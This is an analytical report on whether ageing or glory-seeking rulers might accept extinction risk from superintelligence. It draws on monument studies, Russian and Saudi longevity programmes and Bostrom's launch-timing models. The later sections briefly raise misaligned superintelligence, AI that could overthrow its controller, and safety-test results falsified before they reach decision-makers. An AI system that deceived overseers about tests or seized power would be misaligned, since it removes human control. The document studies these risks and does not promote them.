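In an independent estimate for Congress in May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of such a system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that more than half of the total is for space-based interceptors, satellites that would destroy enemy missiles soon after launch. They have to orbit so low that atmospheric drag limits their working life to about five years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the country would need 7,800 of them and have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 alone would cost about $172 billion, almost as much as Trump's price for the entire system.

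Even at $1.2 trillion, the Golden Dome missile shield would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). That might not show that a leader who built it cared more about a monument than about protection. The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate on a design of its own because the administration had not published one, and the real system could be smaller. A partial shield could still be useful against a few North Korean missiles. Congress had approved only about $24 billion by May 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* (2026), so most of the projected spending can still be avoided.

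### Skyscrapers in autocracies and democracies

*Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects* (Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2019) tests whether leaders with more freedom build more monuments, which individual cases cannot show. It uses skyscrapers, which are easy to count and can be measured the same way everywhere. The data cover 4,704 buildings taller than 150 metres, completed since 1900 in more than 150 countries.

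In one part of the study, the researchers looked at how many new skyscrapers each country built each year. They used fixed effects to compare each country with itself as it became more or less democratic and to remove worldwide trends. Countries built more skyscrapers after becoming more autocratic, even when the researchers accounted for income and urbanization.

The researchers also compared similar buildings under different regimes. Their main measure of waste was the height above the highest occupied floor. In Dubai's Burj Khalifa, this is 244 of 828 metres, or 29 percent. Skyscrapers in autocracies had more unoccupied height on average. Autocracies also built about as many skyscrapers when mostly rural as when mostly urban, while construction in democracies closely followed urbanization and income. Demand for office space cannot easily explain that difference.

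The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Quartz's *Autocrats are more likely to build giant skyscrapers* reports an estimate from an earlier version of the study that a harsh autocracy builds 1.6 more skyscrapers a year than a highly democratic country. This cannot describe typical countries over the whole period, because 4,704 buildings across 150 countries and more than a century average well under one per country per year. A few countries that built very many, above all China, probably strongly influence the estimate.

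Free media and leaders' accountability to voters explained much of the difference between regimes, but legislative constraints did not seem to matter. This suggests that publicity about waste restrains leaders more than a legislature's formal powers to block them do. Publicity may be less effective for a secret weapons programme or a private AI laboratory, because journalists cannot see a neglected safety test the way they can see a useless spire.

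Gjerløw and Knutsen find support for the idea that unaccountable leaders waste more money on prominent buildings. Their study does not isolate a legacy motive, because they also list rewarding cronies with contracts and impressing rivals as reasons to build. It compares types of regime rather than leaders of different ages, so it cannot show whether a ruler builds more as he nears death.

### Why losses alone prove little

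Politicians can have a reason to waste money even if they don't care how history will judge them. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2002) presents a model in which a project attracts a politician because it loses money. He wants to reward a group of voters if they re-elect him, but they have no reason to believe a promise he could break after the election. A loss-making project can offer them a benefit that they will keep only if he wins.

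Suppose a politician can build one of two factories in his home region. Either would cost the government 10 a year to run and pay local workers 3 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. The efficient factory would bring in 12 a year, so any government would keep it open. The region's voters would receive their 3 whoever won the election, so they would have no new reason to support him.

The wasteful factory would bring in only 6. A rival with no ties to the region would close it and save 4 a year. The incumbent cares twice as much about the region's income as about the government's, so to him the factory is worth 6 plus twice 3, or 12, and he would keep it open. The workers know this, so they have a reason to vote for him. He gives up 6 a year in revenue by choosing the wasteful factory, and he will choose it if he values the extra chance of winning more than that revenue.

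The numbers are invented, but the logic applies wherever a politician's supporters doubt that his rivals would continue a project. Anyone who wants to infer a legacy motive from a project's losses must rule out this explanation. It fits a steelworks in a marginal district better than it fits Apollo, which had supporters throughout the country. It also applies only when there is a real chance that the incumbent will lose office, so it cannot explain why autocrats who face no serious election build so many skyscrapers.

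Cost overruns are even weaker evidence of legacy motives because they are so common. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest forecasters should sometimes guess too high and get better with experience, so the researchers concluded that many forecasters had deliberately misled the public to get projects approved.

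That conclusion is open to challenge, because overruns can be common even when the original forecasts contain no overall bias. Projects with underestimated costs are more likely to be approved. Suppose that ten projects would each cost $100 million and that honest estimates range from $70 million to $130 million. If the government builds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will exceed their budgets, although nobody lied.

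In a later article, Flyvbjerg wrote that giant projects attract politicians who enjoy building monuments to themselves and their causes, engineers who enjoy extending what technology can do, and contractors and unions who want money and jobs. A politician's legacy motive may therefore get a project started without explaining why it costs so much. CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome is for its own design over 20 years, so the increase from the earlier $175 billion estimate, though far larger than a typical overrun, is not a like-for-like comparison.

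### Being remembered for restraint

Reagan pursued both kinds of legacy. In March 1983, at 72, he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. In December 1987, at 76, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned their countries' ground-launched medium-range missiles. The two governments then destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

At their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the American notes of the meeting, Reagan imagined that in ten years, when he would be a very old man, they would return to Iceland with each country's last nuclear missile and give a party for the whole world. This is closer to a private statement of a legacy motive than anything on Kennedy's tapes, because Reagan was picturing the world celebrating what he had done as he neared the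 end of his life.

The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. Reagan thought a missile shield would make disarmament safe and offered to share the technology, but Soviet leaders did not believe him. His wish to build the shield, itself a historic project, thus prevented an agreement that might have given him a greater place in history.

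Reagan's turn to arms control has explanations other than a legacy motive. He disliked relying on nuclear retaliation long before he became president, and he proposed eliminating medium-range missiles as early as 1981. He also had no lasting Soviet counterpart until Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the military burden on the Soviet economy. In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. By then, Reagan also needed a success to recover from the scandal over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran. Gorbachev's concessions created the chance for a treaty, though Reagan's wish to be remembered as a peacemaker may have made him more willing to take it.

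A leader who prevents a disaster has difficulty getting credit, because nobody can see the war or accident that did not happen. A treaty partly solves this problem by giving him a signing ceremony. It may also be easier to complete during his term than a dam or a Moon landing, if the other side is willing. But a successor can cancel a treaty more easily than remove a dam. For example, the United States withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it had signed in 1987.

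A head of government who wanted to be remembered for AI could similarly try to build the first superintelligence or sign an agreement to delay it. That motive might lead him to favour a summit over the routine work that makes a system safe, because an agreement would give him something to show the public and six more months of testing would not, even if they prevented a catastrophe.

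## State life-extension programmes and the rulers behind them

Leaders who want to be remembered have usually accepted that they will die, but some rulers also fund research that might postpone their deaths. Russia has made ageing research part of a national health project, and Saudi Arabia has created a foundation for it. Vladimir Putin appears to have a personal interest in the subject, but the Russian programme is probably much smaller than the $26 billion often reported, and most of it concerns ordinary medicine. Neither country's spending shows that its ruler would endanger other people to live longer.

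### The conversation in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, walked with Kim Jong Un to a military parade in Beijing while Chinese state television broadcast the scene live. A microphone caught parts of their conversation.

AFP's report in The Standard, *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025), gives the fullest account of the conversation between Xi and Putin. Xi began with a remark about being 70 "these days". His interpreter told Putin in Russian that in the past people rarely lived past 70, but now a person of 70 is still a child. Putin's reply was inaudible, but the interpreter translated it into Chinese as saying that biotechnology was developing, doctors could keep transplanting human organs, and people could get younger as they aged and might even become immortal. Xi answered that, according to predictions, people might live to 150 this century.

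*Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, attributes the words about immortality to Putin's interpreter rather than Xi's and notes that part of the translation was inaudible. The recording therefore doesn't show exactly what Putin said in Russian. Putin confirmed the conversation later that day and said that Xi had brought up the subject. He summarised it more modestly, telling reporters that better medicine and organ replacement gave humanity hope of a longer active life.

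The figure of 150 came from Xi, although *Putin will 150 Jahre alt werden* ("Putin wants to live to 150"; Conzett, 2026) links it to Putin. In the audible parts of the conversation, neither man said he expected to live that long or linked a longer life to staying in power. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop ageing, because ageing affects the whole body.

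### What the 26 billion dollars covers

Putin announced the "New Health Preservation Technologies" project in February 2024, and it began in 2025. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops ‘Anti-Aging Vaccine’ Targeting Cellular Aging* (2026), it has a budget of more than 2 trillion roubles, or $26.4 billion. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint describes the whole sum as funding for Putin's longevity initiative.

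The figure seems to come from a February 2025 article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti about funding for multiple new national health projects. Another of these projects, "Long and Active Life", pays for ordinary health care. The table gives the main amounts from a Russian municipality's information sheet.

| Part of "Long and Active Life" | Planned spending, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 885.1 |
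| Clinics, hospitals and equipment | 650 |
| National medical research centres | 156.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.2 |
| Hepatitis C | 27 |
| Medical staff | 3.7 |
| Total | 1,779.5 |

If the 2 trillion roubles covers both projects, these items leave about 220 billion, or roughly $3 billion, for "New Health Preservation Technologies". Early federal budget plans gave it less, about 17 billion roubles for 2025 to 2027, but it had three parts then and now has five.

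According to a Russian summary of the project, only one of its five parts is mainly about longevity. That part funds ways to measure biological age (how old a body seems compared with its years), five technologies against ageing and seven treatments made from living cells. Other parts support clinical trials of eight new drugs, research on brain diseases and domestic drug production. By 2030, the government wants Russia to make 90 percent of its essential medicines and 40 percent of its medical devices, which would reduce its exposure to sanctions. The drug company NovaMedica (2025) reported that the project's committee, at its first meeting, discussed drugs for cancer, heart attacks and diabetes as well as technologies to slow cellular ageing.

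Russia's main science foundation also spends little on ageing. The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025) reports that the foundation supported 43 ageing projects between 2021 and 2025, up from seven in the previous five years. But its main grants are worth at most 7 million roubles a year. Even if all 43 projects had received that amount at the same time, they would have cost about 300 million roubles ($3.6 million) a year.

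### Printed organs, pigs and gene therapy

Russian officials hope to replace human organs by 2030 using bioprinters, which build tissue from layers of living cells and supporting material. According to Mint, the scientists involved claim to have printed human cartilage and a mouse thyroid gland. Those results predate the programme. Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024) reports that a private Moscow laboratory, 3D Bioprinting Solutions, made a mouse thyroid construct in 2015 and printed cartilage and thyroid tissue in space in 2018. In December 2023, doctors at a military hospital used a bioprinter to print "skin" directly onto a patient's wound. This could help injured soldiers, but a working kidney or liver is much harder to make because it needs a dense network of blood vessels.

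The second method is to grow human organs inside mini-pigs, on a similar timetable. American surgeons have transplanted gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients since 2024, so the general idea of using pigs is plausible. But those operations treat organ failure, and a new kidney would not rejuvenate an old man's brain or arteries.

In April 2026, Deputy Science Minister Denis Sekirinsky announced work on a gene therapy that would block RAGE, a receptor on the surface of cells. RAGE responds to damaged proteins that build up with age, and this response can cause inflammation. Sekirinsky claims that blocking the receptor can keep cells young. Officials call the treatment a "vaccine against aging", although it would not train the immune system against an infection. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova had earlier said that Russia would start producing an anti-ageing drug between 2028 and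 2030, which leaves little time to show that a treatment makes people live longer. Azeliragon, another drug that blocks RAGE, failed in a large Alzheimer's trial in 2018, although that trial did not test its effect on ageing in general.

The newest work is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the Kurchatov Institute (a large state research centre) and a surgical institute said they had created a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that the Kurchatov Institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species and is studying the organs of animals aged from 18 to over 30.

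The programme has produced little peer-reviewed research in major international journals. Alexander Ostrovsky, who founded 3D Bioprinting Solutions, told the Wall Street Journal that without publications there are no real results. He is not a neutral witness, because he left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and sold his business under what acquaintances described as official pressure. But his claim is easy to check, and the state could answer it by publishing data. Mikhail Batin, a longevity campaigner who has also emigrated, called the quality of Russian work on ageing extremely low. A source close to Gero, a longevity company that left Russia, was more positive about the past, saying that many of the field's most cited researchers worked there before the full-scale war.

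### Kovalchuk and Vorontsova

Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist who heads the Kurchatov Institute, is the programme's main advocate. His brother Yuri, a banker, is also close to Putin. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that Mikhail was obsessed with immortality and took the idea to the president. Two other sources said he had probably lobbied for it. In public, he has been more careful, saying that immortality is difficult to discuss but that science will get better at repairing people. He was less careful in 2015, when he warned Russian legislators that the West was moving towards creating controllable "servant humans".

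The programme seems to have begun under pressure from above. In June 2024, the Health Ministry wrote to research institutes asking for urgent proposals on cellular ageing, brain technologies, the immune system and bioprinting. One doctor said that national projects normally follow meetings and public discussion, but that this letter seemed to have arrived a day after its deadline. Another researcher thought that officials were rushing to carry out an order by any means possible.

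Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist widely reported to be Putin's elder daughter, works on the state genetics programme that Kovalchuk oversees. She also led one of the 43 ageing projects supported by the science foundation. When the United States imposed sanctions on her in April 2022, the Treasury said she led state-funded genetics programmes that had received billions of dollars and that Putin personally oversaw.

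In November 2026, she presented a plan to extend life first to 85 or 90 and then beyond biological limits, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The Greek news site Madata describes these as the aims of the national programme itself. The Russian government's official target is much less ambitious, an average life expectancy of 78 by 2030, achieved mainly through ordinary health care.

### Saudi Arabia's Hevolution Foundation

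Saudi Arabia created the Hevolution Foundation by royal order in December 2018, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs its board, was 33. The foundation can spend up to $1 billion a year on research grants and stakes in biotechnology companies. By February 2025, after about three years of making grants, it had committed a little over $400 million. That was roughly 13 percent of the maximum for that period, and actual payments were probably lower because grants often run for several years. The kingdom's retreat from Neom is another reason not to assume that the foundation's spending will reach its limit.

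Hevolution has a stronger scientific basis than Russia's programme because it funds many researchers at foreign universities, who compete for grants and publish their results. It also contributed $40 million to an international prize for treatments that restore muscle, brain and immune function in older people. Its stated goal is to lengthen the healthy part of life. Saudi Arabia has high rates of diabetes and obesity, so the country could benefit even if nobody lived to 150. Hevolution's founder was 33 and had little immediate need for such treatments, which counts against the idea that states fund longevity research only because old rulers fear death.

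### Why rulers pay for longevity research

The evidence of a personal interest in life extension is stronger for Putin than for Xi or the crown prince. In 2018, Putin advised the Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz to try a cryotherapy chamber, in which people stand in extreme cold, and described the benefits with enthusiasm. He also gave a high state award to Vladimir Khavinson, a gerontologist who promoted anti-ageing treatments made from calf tissue. Khavinson, who died in 2024 at 77, said he wanted to prolong Putin's life because his departure would throw Russia into crisis, an argument that relies on Putin's health instead of a settled succession.

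Public health is also a plausible motive, since the average Russian man lives to about 68, compared with about 76 in the United States. But shorter lives explain spending on cancer and heart disease better than they explain spending on organ printing. A source in the Russian drug industry told Meduza that muscle loss and frailty matter where people live to old age, but that many Russians die before pension age. Conzett reports that specialists doubt whether spectacular research projects are the right way to raise life expectancy. The longevity part of the programme therefore fits the interests of ageing officials better than the needs of most Russians, though this is not true of the wider health budget.

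The 2030 deadline is weak evidence of a personal motive. Putin will turn 78 that year, but other Russian national projects also end in 2030, including those for roads, tourism and machine tools. Prestige might also be a motive, since officials describe the RAGE treatment as a world first.

Ostrovsky thinks the scientists in the programme are probably telling Putin what he wants to hear so that they can secure funding. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem. In the 1920s, Alexander Bogdanov attracted the Kremlin's attention with blood transfusions that he believed would rejuvenate people, but he died in 1928 after experimenting on himself. A decade later, Joseph Stalin praised the physician Oleksandr Bogomolets, who claimed from his research that people could live to 150 but died at 65. Both men may have been sincere, and Bogdanov clearly believed in his treatment enough to risk his life.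 But a ruler who controls research budgets and wants good news is likely to hear exaggerated claims even from honest enthusiasts.

A ruler who believes these promises could think further ahead and so be more careful about disasters that might come decades later. He might also feel less need to rush a historic achievement. But he would have even less reason to name an heir, and if he did live longer, he would have more years in which to start a war.

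Paying for biological research is weak evidence that a ruler would accept danger to the public for a chance at a longer life. If organ printing fails, Russia loses money and some volunteers in medical trials may be harmed. A decision to ignore a serious threat to the public because a treatment might save the ruler would be better evidence, but the published plans of the Russian and Saudi programmes contain no such decision.

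### Artificial intelligence in longevity research

Neither programme depends on advanced AI. The Russian project summary lists cell treatments, bioprinting, drugs and medical devices, but no AI. Researchers often use machine learning to estimate biological age from blood tests and other measurements, but this doesn't require the most powerful systems. Hevolution mainly funds laboratory and clinical research, although some of the scientists it supports probably use AI tools.

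AI companies have linked their technology to life extension more directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has funded the longevity company Retro Biosciences. OpenAI and Retro developed a specialized model to redesign proteins that return adult cells to a younger state. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Both men make some of the decisions about how fast AI develops, though neither is a head of state.

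There is no comparable evidence about rulers. The audible parts of the Beijing conversation concern biotechnology and transplants. Putin and Xi signed agreements during the same visit on subjects including AI, according to Oman Observer, but neither is known to have described AI as a way to prolong his own life. The same is true of Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs both Humain and Hevolution. If a ruler came to share Amodei's expectation, each year of delay in AI development would seem to reduce his chance of a longer life, giving him a selfish reason to accept more risk.

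## Models of how much AI risk a mortal ruler would accept

A ruler who believed that superintelligence could cure ageing would have to weigh the chance that it would save his life against the chance that it would kill everyone, including him. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this choice for people alive today, not for rulers. In its models, people with fewer years left have reason to accept more risk. Under one set of assumptions, the paper's formula implies that a purely selfish person with 10 years to live would launch superintelligence at a 48 percent risk of extinction, while one with 35 years left would wait until the risk had fallen to 21 percent. A ruler's wealth, heirs, rivals and wish for glory could change both figures considerably.

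### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. He assumes that a successful launch would hold each person's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

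In his simplest model, people must launch now or never. The average person has about 40 years left, so launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability of extinction. That holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The general condition is:

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the mortality hazard (the yearly probability of dying) without superintelligence, and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after the launch. In the simplest case, the hazard is one divided by remaining life expectancy, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m0 of 1/40 and an m1 of 1/1,400.

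Age makes little difference to this choice because the potential gain is so large. If life is equally good before and after, the limit on acceptable risk is 97.5 percent for someone with 35 years left and 99.3 percent for someone with 10. Age matters much more if the gain is modest. If success adds only 20 years, the limits for the same two people are 36 percent and 67 percent. These figures, and those below for people with 35 or 10 years left, are illustrative calculations using Bostrom's formulas and do not appear in his paper.

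The simple model also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore adds risk aversion by valuing a life of x years at x to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This lowers the limits for a 20-year gain to about 28 percent for someone with 35 years left and 56 percent for someone with 10. If older people are also more averse to risk, as surveys suggest, the gap between these two limits would be smaller.

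### When waiting makes AI safer

A government that controlled the technology could also delay. Bostrom's next model lets the risk of extinction fall at a steady rate, r, while researchers make the system safer. Another year of waiting then reduces the risk by about r × p. But a person might die during that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded, which costs m0 × (1 − p). After a small correction for the ordinary year of life that he enjoys while waiting, the benefit equals the cost when:

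p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The ruler should wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. For someone with 35 years left, m0 is 0.0286 and the formula gives 0.0279 / 0.1339, or 21 percent. The risk takes 8.3 years to fall that far. The table repeats the calculation for other lifespans, and for someone who values each year of life 3 percent less than the year before.

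| Expected years left | Wait | Risk at launch | Wait with 3% discount | Risk at launch with 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.3 years | 21% | 10.2 years | 17% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% | 6.0 years | 27% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% | 1.6 years | 42% |
| 5 | None | 50% | None | 50% |

Although discounting is a form of impatience, it makes people wait longer here. Most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, so discounting reduces their value much more than it reduces the value of the years a person already expects to have. Bostrom notes that discounting instead shortens the wait if life after success would be far better than life now, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon.

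Bostrom finds that the optimal delay before launch is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. An early launch is better when progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

More risk aversion lengthens the wait only moderately. Appendix tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume an average population, a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after success. With the strongest risk aversion Bostrom considers, a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of nine years. A 20 percent risk justifies a wait of about two years, and a 5 percent risk justifies no wait. If the risk is 80 percent and research cannot reduce it, people should never launch superintelligence.

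### Death rates that rise with age

Bostrom's formula assumes that the yearly chance of dying stays constant until launch, which is reasonable for a whole population but not for one ageing man. Under the formula, someone with a life expectancy of ten years has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying each year. A man of 75 with that life expectancy is actually much less likely than that to die this year and much more likely to die in his late eighties.

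Suppose a man's yearly risk of death is 0.2 percent at 45 and grows by about a tenth each year, reaching 4 percent at 75. He could expect to live about 34 more years at 45 and just over 10 at 75, close to two of the cases in the table. The formula still works if m0 is his yearly risk of death at the time of launch. At 75 he would wait three and a half years and launch at an AI risk of 35 percent, instead of four months and 48 percent. At 45 he would wait nearly 17 years and launch at about 9 percent.

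Both men are more patient than in the simple version because neither is likely to die soon. But the older man now accepts four times as much risk as the younger one, up from a little over twice as much in the simple version. By the same method, a 50-year-old ruler whose cancer gave him a 30 percent chance of dying each year would launch immediately at a 50 percent risk, while a healthy 75-year-old would not.

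### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then test that system and use its abilities in their own work. He models this as weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

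This pattern can greatly reduce the effect of age. Suppose a system is ready today with a 50 percent risk of extinction, and research would cut that risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for six months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year after that. Under the constant-hazard formula, a man with ten years left would wait about nine months and launch at a 26 percent risk. A man with 35 years left would wait 18 months and launch at 21 percent. Both men wait through the first six months because the risk is falling quickly, and even the younger man gains too little to keep waiting once the rate drops to 5 percent.

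Bostrom also models safety tests. In his version, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk of causing extinction, so one with a 20 percent risk would pass four times out of five. If a ruler thinks a system is equally likely to have a 20 percent risk or an 80 percent risk, a single pass lowers his estimate of the risk from 50 percent to 32 percent, and a second pass lowers it to about 24 percent. An old ruler who was willing to accept a 48 percent risk might stop testing after the first pass. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, as Bostrom points out, and only if nobody falsifies the results before they reach the ruler.

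### Growth, mortality and national survival

Faster economic growth, like longer life, can be a reason to take risks with AI. In Bostrom's summary, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The decision depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner will accept a much higher total risk.

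Suppose, in round numbers, that AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, and people initially value a year of life at six times a year's income. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which raises incomes 55-fold at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

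A ruler who is already very rich gains little personally from higher income, so growth alone should not tempt him to risk his life, although he might want it to pay for an army or satisfy the public. Longer life might tempt him, because his money cannot yet buy it. By Bostrom's launch-or-never formula, a treatment that halved his yearly risk of death would be worth a one-off risk of death of up to 50 percent, however rich he was. Unlike Jones's planner, who counts benefits to everyone, a selfish ruler would consider only his own.

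In 2021 Binder analysed a similar choice from the perspective of human survival. In his model, which Bostrom cites, humanity faces a yearly background risk from other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, until someone launches superintelligence. The launch carries its own risk, but success removes the background risk. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a proportion equal to the yearly background risk.

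In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the launch risk falls to about 1 percent, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety work that cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year. But most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or their state's, than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at about 9 percent. A selfish individual with ten years left to live would launch at close to 49 percent, because his yearly risk of death is far higher.

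Binder concludes that better safety techniques could increase the danger if they make a selfish actor willing to launch too soon. If a new technique available to every government cut the launch risk from 12 percent to 8 percent, the threatened government would launch instead of waiting, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* makes the broader point that anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

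### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on them. Haggstrom also thinks the models replace people's real preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

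His other main objection is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning this. He also fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

A commenter on the paper pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of extinction stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the launch-or-never model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people with certainty so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would call that monstrous, but a 97 percent chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors in the first case could rebuild. The commenter added that the problem remains when people can wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch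 in Bostrom's basic timing model still comes when the risk is 32 percent.

Bostrom answered that the launch-or-never model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, but not how much risk is acceptable. It leaves out considerations such as fairness and risk aversion. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were the same. He states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

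In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not endorse, as the whole truth, a view that counts only existing people. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining separately. He addressed consent by comparing the analysis to advice for a patient who still makes the final decision. He admitted that people might well quote the paper out of context, as one critic predicted.

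Another critic in the same discussion argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on a very poor chance of immortality. A defender replied that most people do care mainly about the living, as their spending and falling birth rates suggest. He also cited a survey in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But people who care less about future generations may still care about them somewhat, and even modest concern would lower the risk they should accept.

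These objections are strong if the question is what humanity ought to do, but they weaken the models much less as a description of a ruthless ruler, who may care only about himself and need nobody's consent. The surgery comparison also fits him better in one respect, because he could choose the operation for himself, although he would be forcing everyone else to undergo it too.

### What changes for a ruler

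Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are poor, sick or miserable should prefer an earlier AI launch than people who are satisfied with their lives. A comfortable ruler has more to lose than most people, which is a reason to prefer a later launch. But an old ruler may be both comfortable and close to death, and being close to death is a reason to prefer an earlier one.

He may also fear that superintelligence would end his rule. A system that took over the work of soldiers and officials could make him secure, but it could also help whoever controlled it to overthrow him, or leave no human ruler with real power. A model can represent this by lowering q1, the quality of his life after a technically successful launch. An even chance that success would lead to his overthrow and immediate death has the same effect as halving q1.

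The size of the effect depends on whether the ruler discounts the future. Without discounting, 1,400 years at half the quality is still worth a great deal, so a ruler with ten years left would launch at almost the same risk as before. The table shows the risk at which he would launch with a 3 percent discount rate, again assuming that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | 35 years left | 10 years left |
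|---|---|---|
| Life equally good after success | 17% | 42% |
| Life twice as good after success | 26% | 49% |
| Life half as good after success | Never launches | 29% |
| Treatment arrives ten years after launch | 12% | 26% |

Fear of losing power restrains the younger ruler much more than the older one. He can expect decades in power without superintelligence, so he would not trade them for a life that is far longer but half as good. A ruler with ten years left has less to lose. On these assumptions, a young crown prince who worried about his throne would refuse a gamble that his elderly father would accept.

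The last row covers the possibility that the treatment would come too late. Even a superintelligence might need years to test a therapy on people, and an old ruler could die during the trials. A ten-year delay lowers the older ruler's limit from 42 percent to 26 percent. He would presumably be among the first to receive any treatment, but his position could not speed up the trials.

Heirs are another reason for caution. Bostrom observes that an old person who loves a grandchild may want a later launch, because the grandchild has longer to wait. Suppose a ruler with ten years left cares equally about his own life and that of a child with 50 years left, and trusts his successors to keep to the launch date he chooses. Without discounting, he would wait almost four years and launch at a 33 percent risk. If he cared only about his own life, he would wait four months and launch at 48 percent. Bostrom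 thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out across a whole population, since young people also want to save their parents, but they need not cancel out for one ruler. Most old rulers have outlived their parents and so lack that reason to hurry, while a crown prince with a 90-year-old father might have it.

A ruler who wants people to remember him needs people to survive. If he valued this as highly as his own 1,400 years, then with ten years left he would wait about seven years and launch at 24 percent risk. He might instead want to be the person who built the first superintelligence, and he would lose that chance if he died or a rival built it first.

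Rivalry to be first can matter more than age. Suppose a ruler with 35 years left cares only about being the first to succeed. With no rival, he would wait until the risk fell to 21 percent. If a rival had a 10 percent chance each year of launching first, he would accept a risk of up to 55 percent, so he would launch immediately if the risk were 50 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a ruler who has a 10 percent chance each year of losing office and wants to launch while still in power. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the personal reasons for wanting to go faster, but he leaves them out of his calculations.

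All these figures assume that a failed launch would kill the ruler. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would not necessarily kill everyone, so people might accept a higher risk of misalignment than of extinction. A ruler with bunkers and guards may also expect to survive disasters that kill many of his citizens. If he thought he had an even chance of surviving a failed launch and then living as before, he would accept roughly twice the risk of failure. A selfish ruler therefore has more reason to guard against extinction than against a catastrophe that mostly harms other people.

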